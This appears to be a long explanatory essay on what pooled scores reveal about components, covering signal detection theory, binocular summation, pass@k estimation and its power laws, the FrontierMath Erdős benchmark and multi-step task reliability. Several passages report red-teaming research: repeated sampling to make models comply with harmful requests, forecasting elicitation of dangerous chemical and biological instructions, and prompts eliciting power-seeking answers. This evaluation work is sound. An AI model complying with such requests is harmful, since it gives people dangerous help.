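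This changes what probability summation means, because each extra detector adds a chance of a false alarm as well as a chance of a hit. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) derives the consequences for an observer with two detectors who says yes if either response exceeds the criterion. Suppose each detector alone gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Together they give 97% hits and 29% false alarms. Sensitivity rises from 2 to 2.5, but if half the trials contain a stimulus, the share of correct answers stays at 84%. Counting only the hits would show a gain of 13 percentage points. A single detector could achieve most of that gain with a more lenient criterion, since it would score 93% hits at the same 29% false alarm rate.

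### Different rules with the same threshold

Many experiments avoid the criterion by showing two intervals, one of which contains the stimulus, and asking which it was. Under probability summation, the observer picks the interval that produced the largest single response in any detector. For two equally sensitive detectors, the first one leads to a correct answer when its response t to the stimulus exceeds three others: the second detector's response in the same interval and both noise responses in the empty interval. Averaging over all values of t, and doubling because the second detector could equally well have had the largest response, gives

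P(correct) = 2 ∫ φ(t − d′) Φ(t)² Φ(t − d′) dt

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Kingdom and his co-authors generalised this formula to any number of stimuli, detectors and intervals.

Additive summation is easier to calculate. Suppose each stimulated detector contributes a signal of (cx)^τ, where c is its gain and τ describes how steeply its response grows with stimulus strength. With n equal components, the signals add up to n(cx)^τ. The noises add too, but they are independent and partly cancel, so the noise from Q monitored detectors has a standard deviation of only √Q. Therefore

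d′ = n(cx)^τ / √Q

The number Q depends on attention. An observer who knows which components will appear can monitor only the relevant detectors, so Q = n. Kingdom and colleagues call this a matched attention window. If the experimenter mixes trials with different components, the observer has to monitor every detector that might matter, and Q stays the same whatever appears, which is a fixed attention window. Solving the equation for the strength that gives a chosen d′ yields the following thresholds for four components, relative to the threshold for one.

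| Response of each detector | Matched window | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to strength (τ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to strength squared (τ = 2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With a square-law response and matched attention, additive summation of four components lowers the threshold to 4^(−1/4), or 0.71, of its value for one component, the same as Quick pooling with a slope of 4. Probability summation under signal detection theory gives much the same answer. In simulations by Kingdom and colleagues with a square-law response and a fixed window, the threshold fell as the number of components raised to a power between −0.30 and −0.21, depending on how many detectors the observer monitored. Four components would then lower the threshold to between 0.66 and 0.75 of its one-component value. The fourth-root rule that had seemed to confirm probability summation was therefore equally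 good evidence for additive summation.

Meese and Summers argue that observers do add signals across a striped patch, and that the usual experiment hides this. Widening the patch extends it onto less sensitive parts of the retina, so the threshold improves little even if the observer adds signals from the whole patch. They kept the width constant and compared a full patch with one in which a checkerboard of regions had faded out. Filling in the faded regions doubled the total contrast and improved the threshold by about 5 decibels, a factor of 1.8, far more than they got by widening the patch to double its area. A model that squared the signals and added them fitted these results after some refinements, including changing the exponent from 2 to 2.4. One of the experimenters was the only observer in the first version, but the effect recurred in seven students. In this model, thresholds hardly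 improve beyond eight stripes although summation covers 50, so added components can still be contributing when a pooled threshold has stopped improving.

The slope of the psychometric function can distinguish some of these accounts. With a fixed window, an observer looking for one component also monitors detectors that contain only noise. When the stimulus is weak, the largest response usually comes from one of these detectors, so performance stays near chance. It then rises steeply as the stimulus becomes strong enough to exceed all the noise. As more components appear, fewer of the monitored detectors are irrelevant, so the curve becomes shallower. In the simulations, going from one component to four lowers the slope by about a quarter. Under additive summation, the slope depends on τ and not on the number of components.

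High-threshold theory also predicts a constant slope, so the slope test is informative only once other evidence has ruled that theory out. The test can be decisive when combined with thresholds. In *Grid-texture mechanisms in human vision*, a study of how people detect faint grids of small patches, only one of four models reproduced both the thresholds and the slopes, and adjusting the other three did not make them fit. But estimating slopes precisely takes a lot of data. In one condition of the experiment described next, the fitted slope was 4.87 with a standard error of 3.6.

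### An experiment with two eyes

Kingdom and colleagues applied their formulas to vision with one eye and with both. The stimuli were small, blurred patches of stripes, tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. A mirror device presented them to the left eye, the right eye or both for 150 milliseconds, and the observer chose which of two intervals contained the patch. In one set of sessions both eyes saw left-tilted stripes, in another both saw right-tilted stripes, and in a third the two eyes saw opposite tilts. Each session mixed left-eye, right-eye and two-eye trials in random order, so the attention window was fixed at two detectors.

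For each observer and pair of tilts, the researchers fitted the additive model and the probability model to all three psychometric functions at once. The last column below gives the two-eye advantage, which is the threshold with one eye divided by the threshold with both. The column before it shows how many times more probable the data were under the better model, calculated from the published fits in which both eyes have the same τ.

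| Observer | Tilts | Better model | Times more probable | Two-eye advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.S. | Both right | Additive | 30 | 1.41 |
| G.S. | Both left | Additive | 3 | 1.16 |
| G.S. | Opposite | Probability | 2.6 | 1.17 |
| F.K. | Both right | Additive | 12 | 1.45 |
| F.K. | Both left | Additive | 380 | 1.62 |
| F.K. | Opposite | Probability | 520 | 1.27 |

This result agrees with earlier studies, in which the eyes' signals add when the patterns match and combine by probability summation when the patterns are at right angles. F.K.'s results support it strongly, but for G.S. the two models fit almost equally well in two of the three comparisons. G.S.'s results also show that thresholds alone reveal little. G.S. gained almost exactly the same advantage with matching left tilts as with opposite tilts, yet a different model fitted better in each case. The additive model could fit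 the small gain with left tilts partly because τ was free to vary. Its fitted value was 2.9 for left tilts and 2.4 for right tilts.

Other reasons for caution are that both observers were among the paper's authors and that many of the fits failed a conventional test of whether the model matched the data, although Kingdom and colleagues point out that any model would fail such a test with enough trials. The size of the advantage also varies considerably between studies. *Binocular Summation Revisited* (Baker, Lygo and colleagues, 2018) combined 65 studies and found an average advantage significantly above the textbook value of √2, or 1.41. The advantage depended on how fine the stripes were, how fast they flickered and how evenly matched the observer's eyes were. Square-law addition with a fixed window gives exactly √2 for evenly matched eyes, so within that model a larger advantage implies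 a less steep response.

Members of the same group applied the method to the deformed circles, but it could not separate the models. Several earlier studies had rejected probability summation for these shapes because thresholds fell faster with the number of bulges than Quick pooling allowed. Baldwin and colleagues found that thresholds fell at about the same rate as in those studies, but that probability summation under signal detection theory could explain it, so the earlier conclusion had depended on the theory used to calculate the prediction. With one circle, the probability model predicted held-out data better for three observers and the additive model did for two. With four circles, the probability model predicted better for all three observers tested, but by small margins.

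Baldwin and colleagues also found that observers improved steadily with extra bulges only when the number and position of the bulges varied unpredictably from trial to trial. When observers knew in advance where the bulges would be, extra ones hardly helped. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that these observers watched just one bulge. A pooled threshold from those sessions would have described their use of a single bulge, though the same people could use all four.

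### How much a gain in sensitivity can show

Jones examined the problem more generally by comparing fourteen rules for combining two sources of information. The following are some of the largest gains in d′ that different rules allow when both sources are equally informative.

| Rule | Largest gain in d′ |
|---|---|
| Use one source and ignore the other | 0% |
| Probability summation | about 25% |
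| Add the sources, with independent noise in each | 41% |
| Add the sources, with noise only after the addition | 100% |

A gain of 100% or more would rule out all but two of the fourteen rules. Smaller gains are much more common and rule out few, because each rule's figure is a maximum that an observer who applies the rule badly won't reach. Jones counts seven rules compatible with a gain of 25%. Measurement error makes the rules even harder to tell apart. It would take at least 400 trials to distinguish probability summation from the use of a single source with 95% confidence. If one source is half as informative as the other, even ideal addition with independent noise improves d′ by only 12%.

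The size of the gain also doesn't show how many sources an observer used. With five equally good sources and independent noise, an observer could get a gain of √3 by adding three and ignoring two, or by using all five but giving some too much weight and others too little.

Jones proposes changing each source separately and measuring how the responses change. The experimenter can make the sources disagree, for example by presenting a flash slightly to the left of a beep. Where the observer points then shows how much weight each source received. The experimenter can also add a small random change to each source on every trial and measure how strongly the responses follow each one. These weights, together with d′, exclude far more rules than d′ alone. But an observer who relies on the flash on half the trials and the beep on the other half has the same average weights as one who always uses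 both equally. Pointing helps distinguish them, because the first observer will point to two separate places and the second will point between them. Even so, he warns that ordinary measurement error often leaves several rules compatible with both the sensitivity and the weights.

Another way to get more from the data is to use every combination of presence and absence. Mulligan and Shaw (1980), in *Multimodal signal detection*, presented a light, a tone, both or neither, and recorded how often observers failed to report a signal. If the observer makes a separate decision about each sense, the rate of "no" answers in each condition is the product of one factor for vision and one for hearing. It follows that

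no(both) × no(neither) = no(light) × no(tone)

whatever the shape of the noise. If the observer adds the two signals instead, and the noise is normal with constant variance, the corresponding z values add: z(both) + z(neither) = z(light) + z(tone). If the observer attends to only one sense on each trial, the plain rates add. Suppose observers say no to 90% of the blank trials and to 60% of the trials with either signal alone. They should then say no to 40% of the trials with both signals if they decide separately, 30% if they attend to one sense at a time and 22% if they add. With four students and 600 to 800 trials each, the results favoured separate decisions with attention shared between the senses. No pooled score could have supported that conclusion, because the test needs the single-signal and blank trials.

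No single pooling rule seems to hold for all kinds of parts. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) surveyed 23 papers and placed their results on a scale from 0, where extra parts don't help, to 1, where the observer combines them ideally. Probability summation in visual detection scores about 0.57. The average was 0.89 when the parts seemed to belong to one object, such as a bar that people could see and touch, and 0.37 when they seemed to be different things. People combined the sight and sound of a word fairly well, at 0.76, but the letters within a printed word very poorly, at 0.1. For most papers, Dubois and his co-authors had to guess whether observers had perceived one object or two, so that division is uncertain. Still, the scores vary so widely that one can't safely assume a pooling rule and use it to infer the components from a pooled score.

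### Shared noise

Most of these predictions assume that noise is independent across detectors. If every detector has the same noise, adding their responses can't cancel it. Kingdom and colleagues note that the gain also disappears under probability summation when the noise is completely correlated.

For additive summation, the size of the loss is easy to derive. Let n detectors have equal sensitivity, noise with a variance of 1, and a correlation of ρ between each pair. The signals add up to n times one signal. The variance of the summed noise is n + n(n − 1)ρ, because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation gives

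pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Combining two detectors with independent noise improves sensitivity (d′) by 41%, but the improvement is only 15% if their noise has a correlation of 0.5. Even weak correlation limits the benefit of using many detectors. A hundred independent detectors would raise d′ tenfold, but with a correlation of 0.1 they raise it only threefold, and adding more could never raise it by more than a factor of 3.2. Negative correlation increases the benefit, because errors in one detector then tend to offset errors in another.

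Jones explains that inverting the formula to calculate ρ from a smaller-than-expected gain rarely works, because bad weights or a weaker rule such as probability summation could equally well have produced that gain. The reliable method would be to record each detector's response on the same trial and correlate the responses. This is difficult with people, because asking for two judgements at once may change both.

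### From detectors to AI models

Vision researchers control the stimulus exactly, can cover one eye, and can run thousands of trials, yet they still can't infer from a pooled threshold what the components can do or how they combine. An AI evaluator with only a pooled score and fewer controls is in a weaker position. This negative result therefore carries over to AI evaluation more safely than the specific combination rules and their exponents do. For example, nobody should expect four equally good abilities to change an AI model's threshold by a factor of 0.71.

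One reason is that task difficulty, unlike contrast, is not a physical intensity. Doubling a pattern's contrast changes the input to both eyes in the same way. Doubling the time a human needs for a task can place no extra demand on one required ability while demanding more of another than the model has. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for short tasks, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AIs. The exponents also depend on the choice of scale. If an analyst measured stimulus strength by x² instead of x, a slope of 4 would become a slope of 2, and the same four detectors would lower the threshold to 0.50 instead of 0.71. There are physical reasons to prefer one scale for contrast, but the scale for difficulty is only a convention.

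Many AI tests also lack blank trials. If every program in a test contains a security flaw, a model that reports a flaw in every program may score very well. Without flawless programs, the evaluator can't measure the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. A higher score could then come from better detection or from a more lenient criterion.

The assumption of independent failures is the most doubtful. Much of the noise in an eye is new on every trial, so a second look can succeed where the first one failed. But two attempts by an AI model share the same training and usually the same prompt and tools, so if the model lacks knowledge that the task requires, both will fail. That may be why GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Different approaches within a single attempt may also share weaknesses. For example, a model can look for a fault in a program by reading it or running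 it, but neither will help if the model misunderstands what the program should do.

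## What does one success in many attempts show?

Two attempts by the same AI model share its weaknesses, but chance can still make one succeed where the other fails. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is probability summation with repeated attempts in place of separate detectors. If each attempt starts afresh and succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

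pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole test, pass@k is the average of this quantity over tasks. The formula still holds when the attempts share a weakness, because the weakness gives that task a low p, and p can differ greatly between tasks.

An evaluator has to estimate pass@k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this consistently gives too low a figure. The paper uses a different formula:

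estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Any one group of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share has the same expected value, and the estimate is right on average. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 126 omit the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The obvious method gives 41%. The formula works only for k up to n, so it can't predict the result of more attempts than the evaluator made.

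Two models can both have a pass@1 of 10% even if the first has a 10% chance on every task, while the second always passes one task in ten and never passes the others. With ten attempts per task, the first model's score rises to 65% and the second's stays at 10%. Other models with a pass@1 of 10% fall between these extremes, so the gain from extra attempts measures how evenly a model's chances are spread over the tasks.

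Even one extra attempt is informative. On a single task, pass@2 is 2p − p². Averaging over tasks and rearranging gives

variance of p across tasks = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2 − (pass@1)²

The first model has a pass@2 of 19%, so the variance in its success rates across tasks is zero. The second has a pass@2 of 10%, which gives a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Each further attempt adds a higher power of p, a task's success rate, and the complete curve, for every k, would determine what share of the tasks has each success rate, but not which tasks they are. A model that is good at bug fixes and bad at web research would have the same curve if the two sets of success rates were swapped.

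### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than its tasks

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several open models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix reported bugs in real software, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

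Brown and colleagues found that, over a whole benchmark, the negative logarithm of pass@k roughly followed a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. This quantity is close to the failure rate when that rate is small. The power law fit most models and tasks well but some poorly, especially on a set of formal proofs. The pattern was puzzling because failure on a single task should fall much faster, exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, every 22 extra attempts cut the failure rate about tenfold.

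Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, first checked that individual tasks behave as expected. They used the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and another group's repeated attempts to get leading models of the time to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem and request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The power law must therefore come from averaging across tasks, specifically from those with very small success rates.

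The effect is easiest to derive if p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k simply replaces β with β + k, so the average is a ratio of two Beta integrals:

average failure = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k))

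where Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions. For large k, Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) approaches k^(−α), so the average failure rate approaches a constant times k^(−α), which is a power law. The parameter β affects only the constant. The reason is that k attempts will usually solve a task whose p is well above 1/k and usually fail on one whose p is well below it. The tasks still unsolved are roughly those with p below 1/k, and under this distribution their share shrinks as k^(−α).

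The table compares the two models described above with a third whose success rates also average 10% and follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. Each entry is the share of tasks still unsolved.

| Attempts per task | 10% on every task | Beta distribution | One task in ten always, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% | 90% |
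| 1,000 | 0% | 6.5% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that failure follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). This also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose resistance to the attacks fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded at least once within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

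The exponent of an aggregate curve therefore describes how a model's hardest tasks are distributed. It doesn't measure how hard any particular task is, and distinguishing a task with a p of one in a million from an impossible one takes something like a million attempts. A power law also can't continue forever on a real benchmark, because the number of tasks is finite. Eventually only the hardest task remains, and the curve either falls exponentially or, if that task is impossible, levels off. Llama-3-70B failed on only one of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues took from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

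Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. When the success rate p is small, pass@k is nearly 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on pk. A model whose success rates are all a tenth of another's therefore needs ten times as many attempts for the same score. A better model would produce such a shift if its success rates on hard tasks were all higher by the same factor, but factors that differ between tasks could produce the same curves.

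Because the curve depends on the distribution of p, an analyst can predict the curve by fitting the distribution. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this method recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to predict pass@k for more attempts than anyone has made, by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over a fitted Beta distribution. Such predictions depend most on the tasks with no successes so far. For those tasks, the data show only that p is small, so the estimate of how small comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

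### After no successes at all

If n attempts at a task all fail, p could still be above zero. The probability of n failures is (1 − p)^n, and the exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were above this bound, at least one success would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 attempts the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 26% after ten failures, 3% after a hundred and 0.03% after ten thousand.

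These bounds are weaker than they may seem. After n failures, p could still equal the bound, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success in the next n attempts. The pass@k estimator gives zero after n failures for every k up to n. The estimator is correct on average, but a zero doesn't rule out success in further attempts. All eight Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. If p were 0.03% on one of those problems, which is the bound for 10,000 failures, a million attempts would produce about 300 correct programs.

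Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from such failures by measuring how probable a behaviour is, not only whether it occurs. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a researcher can calculate the chance of an exact text even if the text is too unlikely ever to appear in a sample. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then receive billions, so much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast of that risk therefore depends on the upper tail of the distribution across queries, whereas pass@k for large k depends on the lower tail.

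Their method uses only the ten most effective test queries. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line. The line means that −log p for the most effective query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most effective query in a hundred has a p of e^(−8), or 0.03%, and the most effective in a thousand has a p of e^(−4), or 1.8%. Since −log p has halved from 8 to 4, the forecast is e^(−2), or 14%, for ten thousand queries and e^(−1), or 37%, for a hundred thousand.

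They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

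In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence, whose probability is easy to calculate, but producing it isn't the same as giving useful help. In a smaller and more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a substance-specific keyword. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was 17 percentage points, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when it would exceed 50%. In a third test, they forecast how often the wording of a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 points, but it was 14 points on the questions where no test prompt had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer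 would need a forecast.

The forecasts provide more information than a count of zero, but they rely on two assumptions that the count doesn't. The first is that the tail continues in a straight line beyond the tested queries, and ten points are not many for fitting that line. The second is that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generator, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt their queries to what the model does.

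### Any, most or all

An evaluator can count a task as passed if at least one attempt succeeds, if most succeed, or only if all succeed. These are the chances of passing a task with five attempts under each rule.

| Chance per attempt | Any of five | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 25% | 76% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% | 33% |
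| 95% | 100% | 99.9% | 77% |

As the number of attempts grows, the score under the first rule approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of passing. The score under the second rule approaches the share that it is more likely to pass than fail, and the score under the third approaches the share that it never fails. The choice of rule can therefore reverse a ranking. With five attempts per task, the model that has a 10% chance on every task scores 41% under the first rule and 0.9% under the second, while the model that always passes a tenth of the tasks scores 10% under both.

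Requiring every attempt to succeed is the right test for someone who will rely on the model repeatedly and can't check its work. The test is severe, since a model with a 99% chance of completing a task will complete it a hundred times in a row only 37% of the time. The tail of the distribution of p near 1 determines how fast the score falls as k grows. If p follows a Beta distribution, the all-correct score declines as k^(−β), by the earlier derivation with α and β exchanged.

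Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. To label each problem as within a model's ability or outside it, they had the model attempt it five times. For open-ended mathematics, one correct answer was enough. For multiple-choice science they required at least three, because guessing succeeds more often there. With four options, a model that only guesses has a 76% chance of at least one correct answer in five, but only a 10% chance of three or more. A problem that the model solves once in five attempts therefore counts as within its ability if it is a mathematics problem, but not if it is a science problem. Yang and colleagues accept that their labels define capability relative to this procedure.

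### Finding the success

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They then tried to choose one answer without the answer key, by taking the most common answer, using a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), or combining the two. Over the same range, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

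Voting selects the most common answer, which, as attempts accumulate, becomes the one the model is most likely to give. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts therefore never wins the vote. More attempts can raise pass@k to nearly 100%, while voting accuracy stays at the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most likely answer.

Rare correct answers might also be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 10,000 random guesses have a more than 99.99% chance of including it. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged it sound in more than 90% of cases. On problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of the 15 answers had sound reasoning, and three of the other four came from the problem with the faulty answer key. This is good evidence that luck didn't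 produce most of those successes. But GSM8K is the easier of the two mathematics sets, and few of the answers checked were as rare as one in a thousand.

An imperfect checker becomes less trustworthy as correct answers become rarer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About 9% of the answers it accepts will be correct, and extra attempts won't change that percentage. Unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, are also imperfect checkers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program, so a faulty program might pass on a lucky run. Tests can also be too strict. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one program the dataset lists as correct.

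### Sixty-eight open problems

A success is easiest to recognise in mathematical proof, because software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that no one had settled by August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean.

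A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate of a model that fails all 68 is 4.3%, above Astra's score.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that this isn't a benchmark score, because budgets varied and some problems got more attempts than others. The results for the five problems were as follows.

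| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated attempts show that Astra's 3% success rate comes from a few problems, two of which it solves reliably for under $300. If it had a 3% chance on every problem, its chance of solving a given problem six times out of six would be less than one in a billion. The other four models all failed on both of the problems that Astra solves reliably, which is better evidence of its lead than the scores are. Astra also sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126.

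They calculate from the 3% score that a solution costs about $10,000 on average. But no problem in the table had a cost per solution near that average, and nobody knows whether most of the other problems could be solved at any cost. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all attempts together, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and gained three more solutions.

The budget is part of what defines an attempt. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the benchmark, so Epoch's software calculated the model's costs at about half the eventual rate, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and discarded a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, because it had cost $405. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored three out of 68.

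Epoch AI also completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 other problems. All 172 attempts failed, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on Astra's average success rate across them. The corresponding bound for any single problem is much higher, at 78% after two failures and 45% after five. Some failures may also reflect difficulty with Lean rather than with the mathematics. Epoch gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof needed.

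Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Astra had failed in all of Epoch's earlier attempts on at least twelve of the 17. A verified proof shows that the system had some chance of finding it, but estimating that chance requires the number of failures, which often goes unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "[s]uccesses are announced and failures are not."

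## What does success on a long task show about its steps?

With pass@k, one success among many attempts is enough. A long task usually works the other way round, because one failed step can ruin the whole job. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a task with n steps is the product of their success rates:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 93.3% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing the task. So does a model that always succeeds at nine of the steps and succeeds at the other half the time. The table shows how the two cases differ when a person takes over one step and always gets it right.

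| Steps | Chance of finishing | With help on one step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 93.3%, independent | 50% | 54% |
| Nine certain, one at 50% | 50% | 100% if it is the weak step, otherwise 50% |
| Ten at 50%, which all succeed or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows the all-or-nothing model from the opening example. Helping it with one step does not make it more likely to complete the task, because on a bad run the other nine steps still fail.

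The pass rate on a long task sets a lower bound on the success rate of each necessary step. If every step is necessary, the task can't succeed more often than its weakest step, so a 50% pass rate means that each step succeeds at least half the time. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. How far the steps' success rates exceed that bound depends on how their failures overlap. With ten equally hard steps and a 50% pass rate, each step's success rate would be 50% if the steps always fail together, 93.3% if they are independent, or 95% if no two ever fail in the same run, since ten separate 5% failure rates add up to 50%.

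The product rule also holds when the steps aren't independent, if each factor is the chance of completing a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Those chances can differ greatly from the success rates measured by testing each step separately. For example, a model that is good at writing database queries may be bad at writing one that fits the code it produced an hour earlier.

A step's success rate also depends on whether the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose a model gets a step right 74% of the time, always notices its mistakes and can try once more. It then completes the step about 93% of the time, and ten such steps again give a 50% chance of finishing. The pass rate doesn't distinguish a model that rarely makes mistakes from one that often makes and corrects them.

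Multiplying the success rates for each part works well in some settings. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* cites MATH², whose problems each combine several skills from the MATH benchmark. Models solved these at roughly the product of their solve rates for the separate skills. But this calculation requires the separate rates, which can't be worked out from the combined rate alone. A combined rate of 56% could come from two skills at 80% and 70%, both at about 75%, or one at 100% and the other at 56%.

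### Sudden jumps from gradual gains

Multiplication can also distort the picture of how a capability developed. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all its tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time) match the answer key. If each token's chance of being correct is independent of the others, steady improvement in per-token accuracy produces these scores.

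| Success rate per token | Ten-token answers | Thirty-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

On the thirty-token answers, a model still scores almost zero after its per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, so it appears to have learned nothing. Raising per-token accuracy to 99% then brings its score to 74%.

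This became central to a dispute over whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance typically stays at chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might be an artefact of the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that scores requiring an exact match jumped, while the probability the same models gave to individual tokens changed smoothly and predictably with scale.

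Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. In an appendix, they rescored three tasks that require written answers, using several metrics that give partial credit, and the jump remained under every metric. They concluded that exact matching could not fully explain the jump, though they tested only three tasks.

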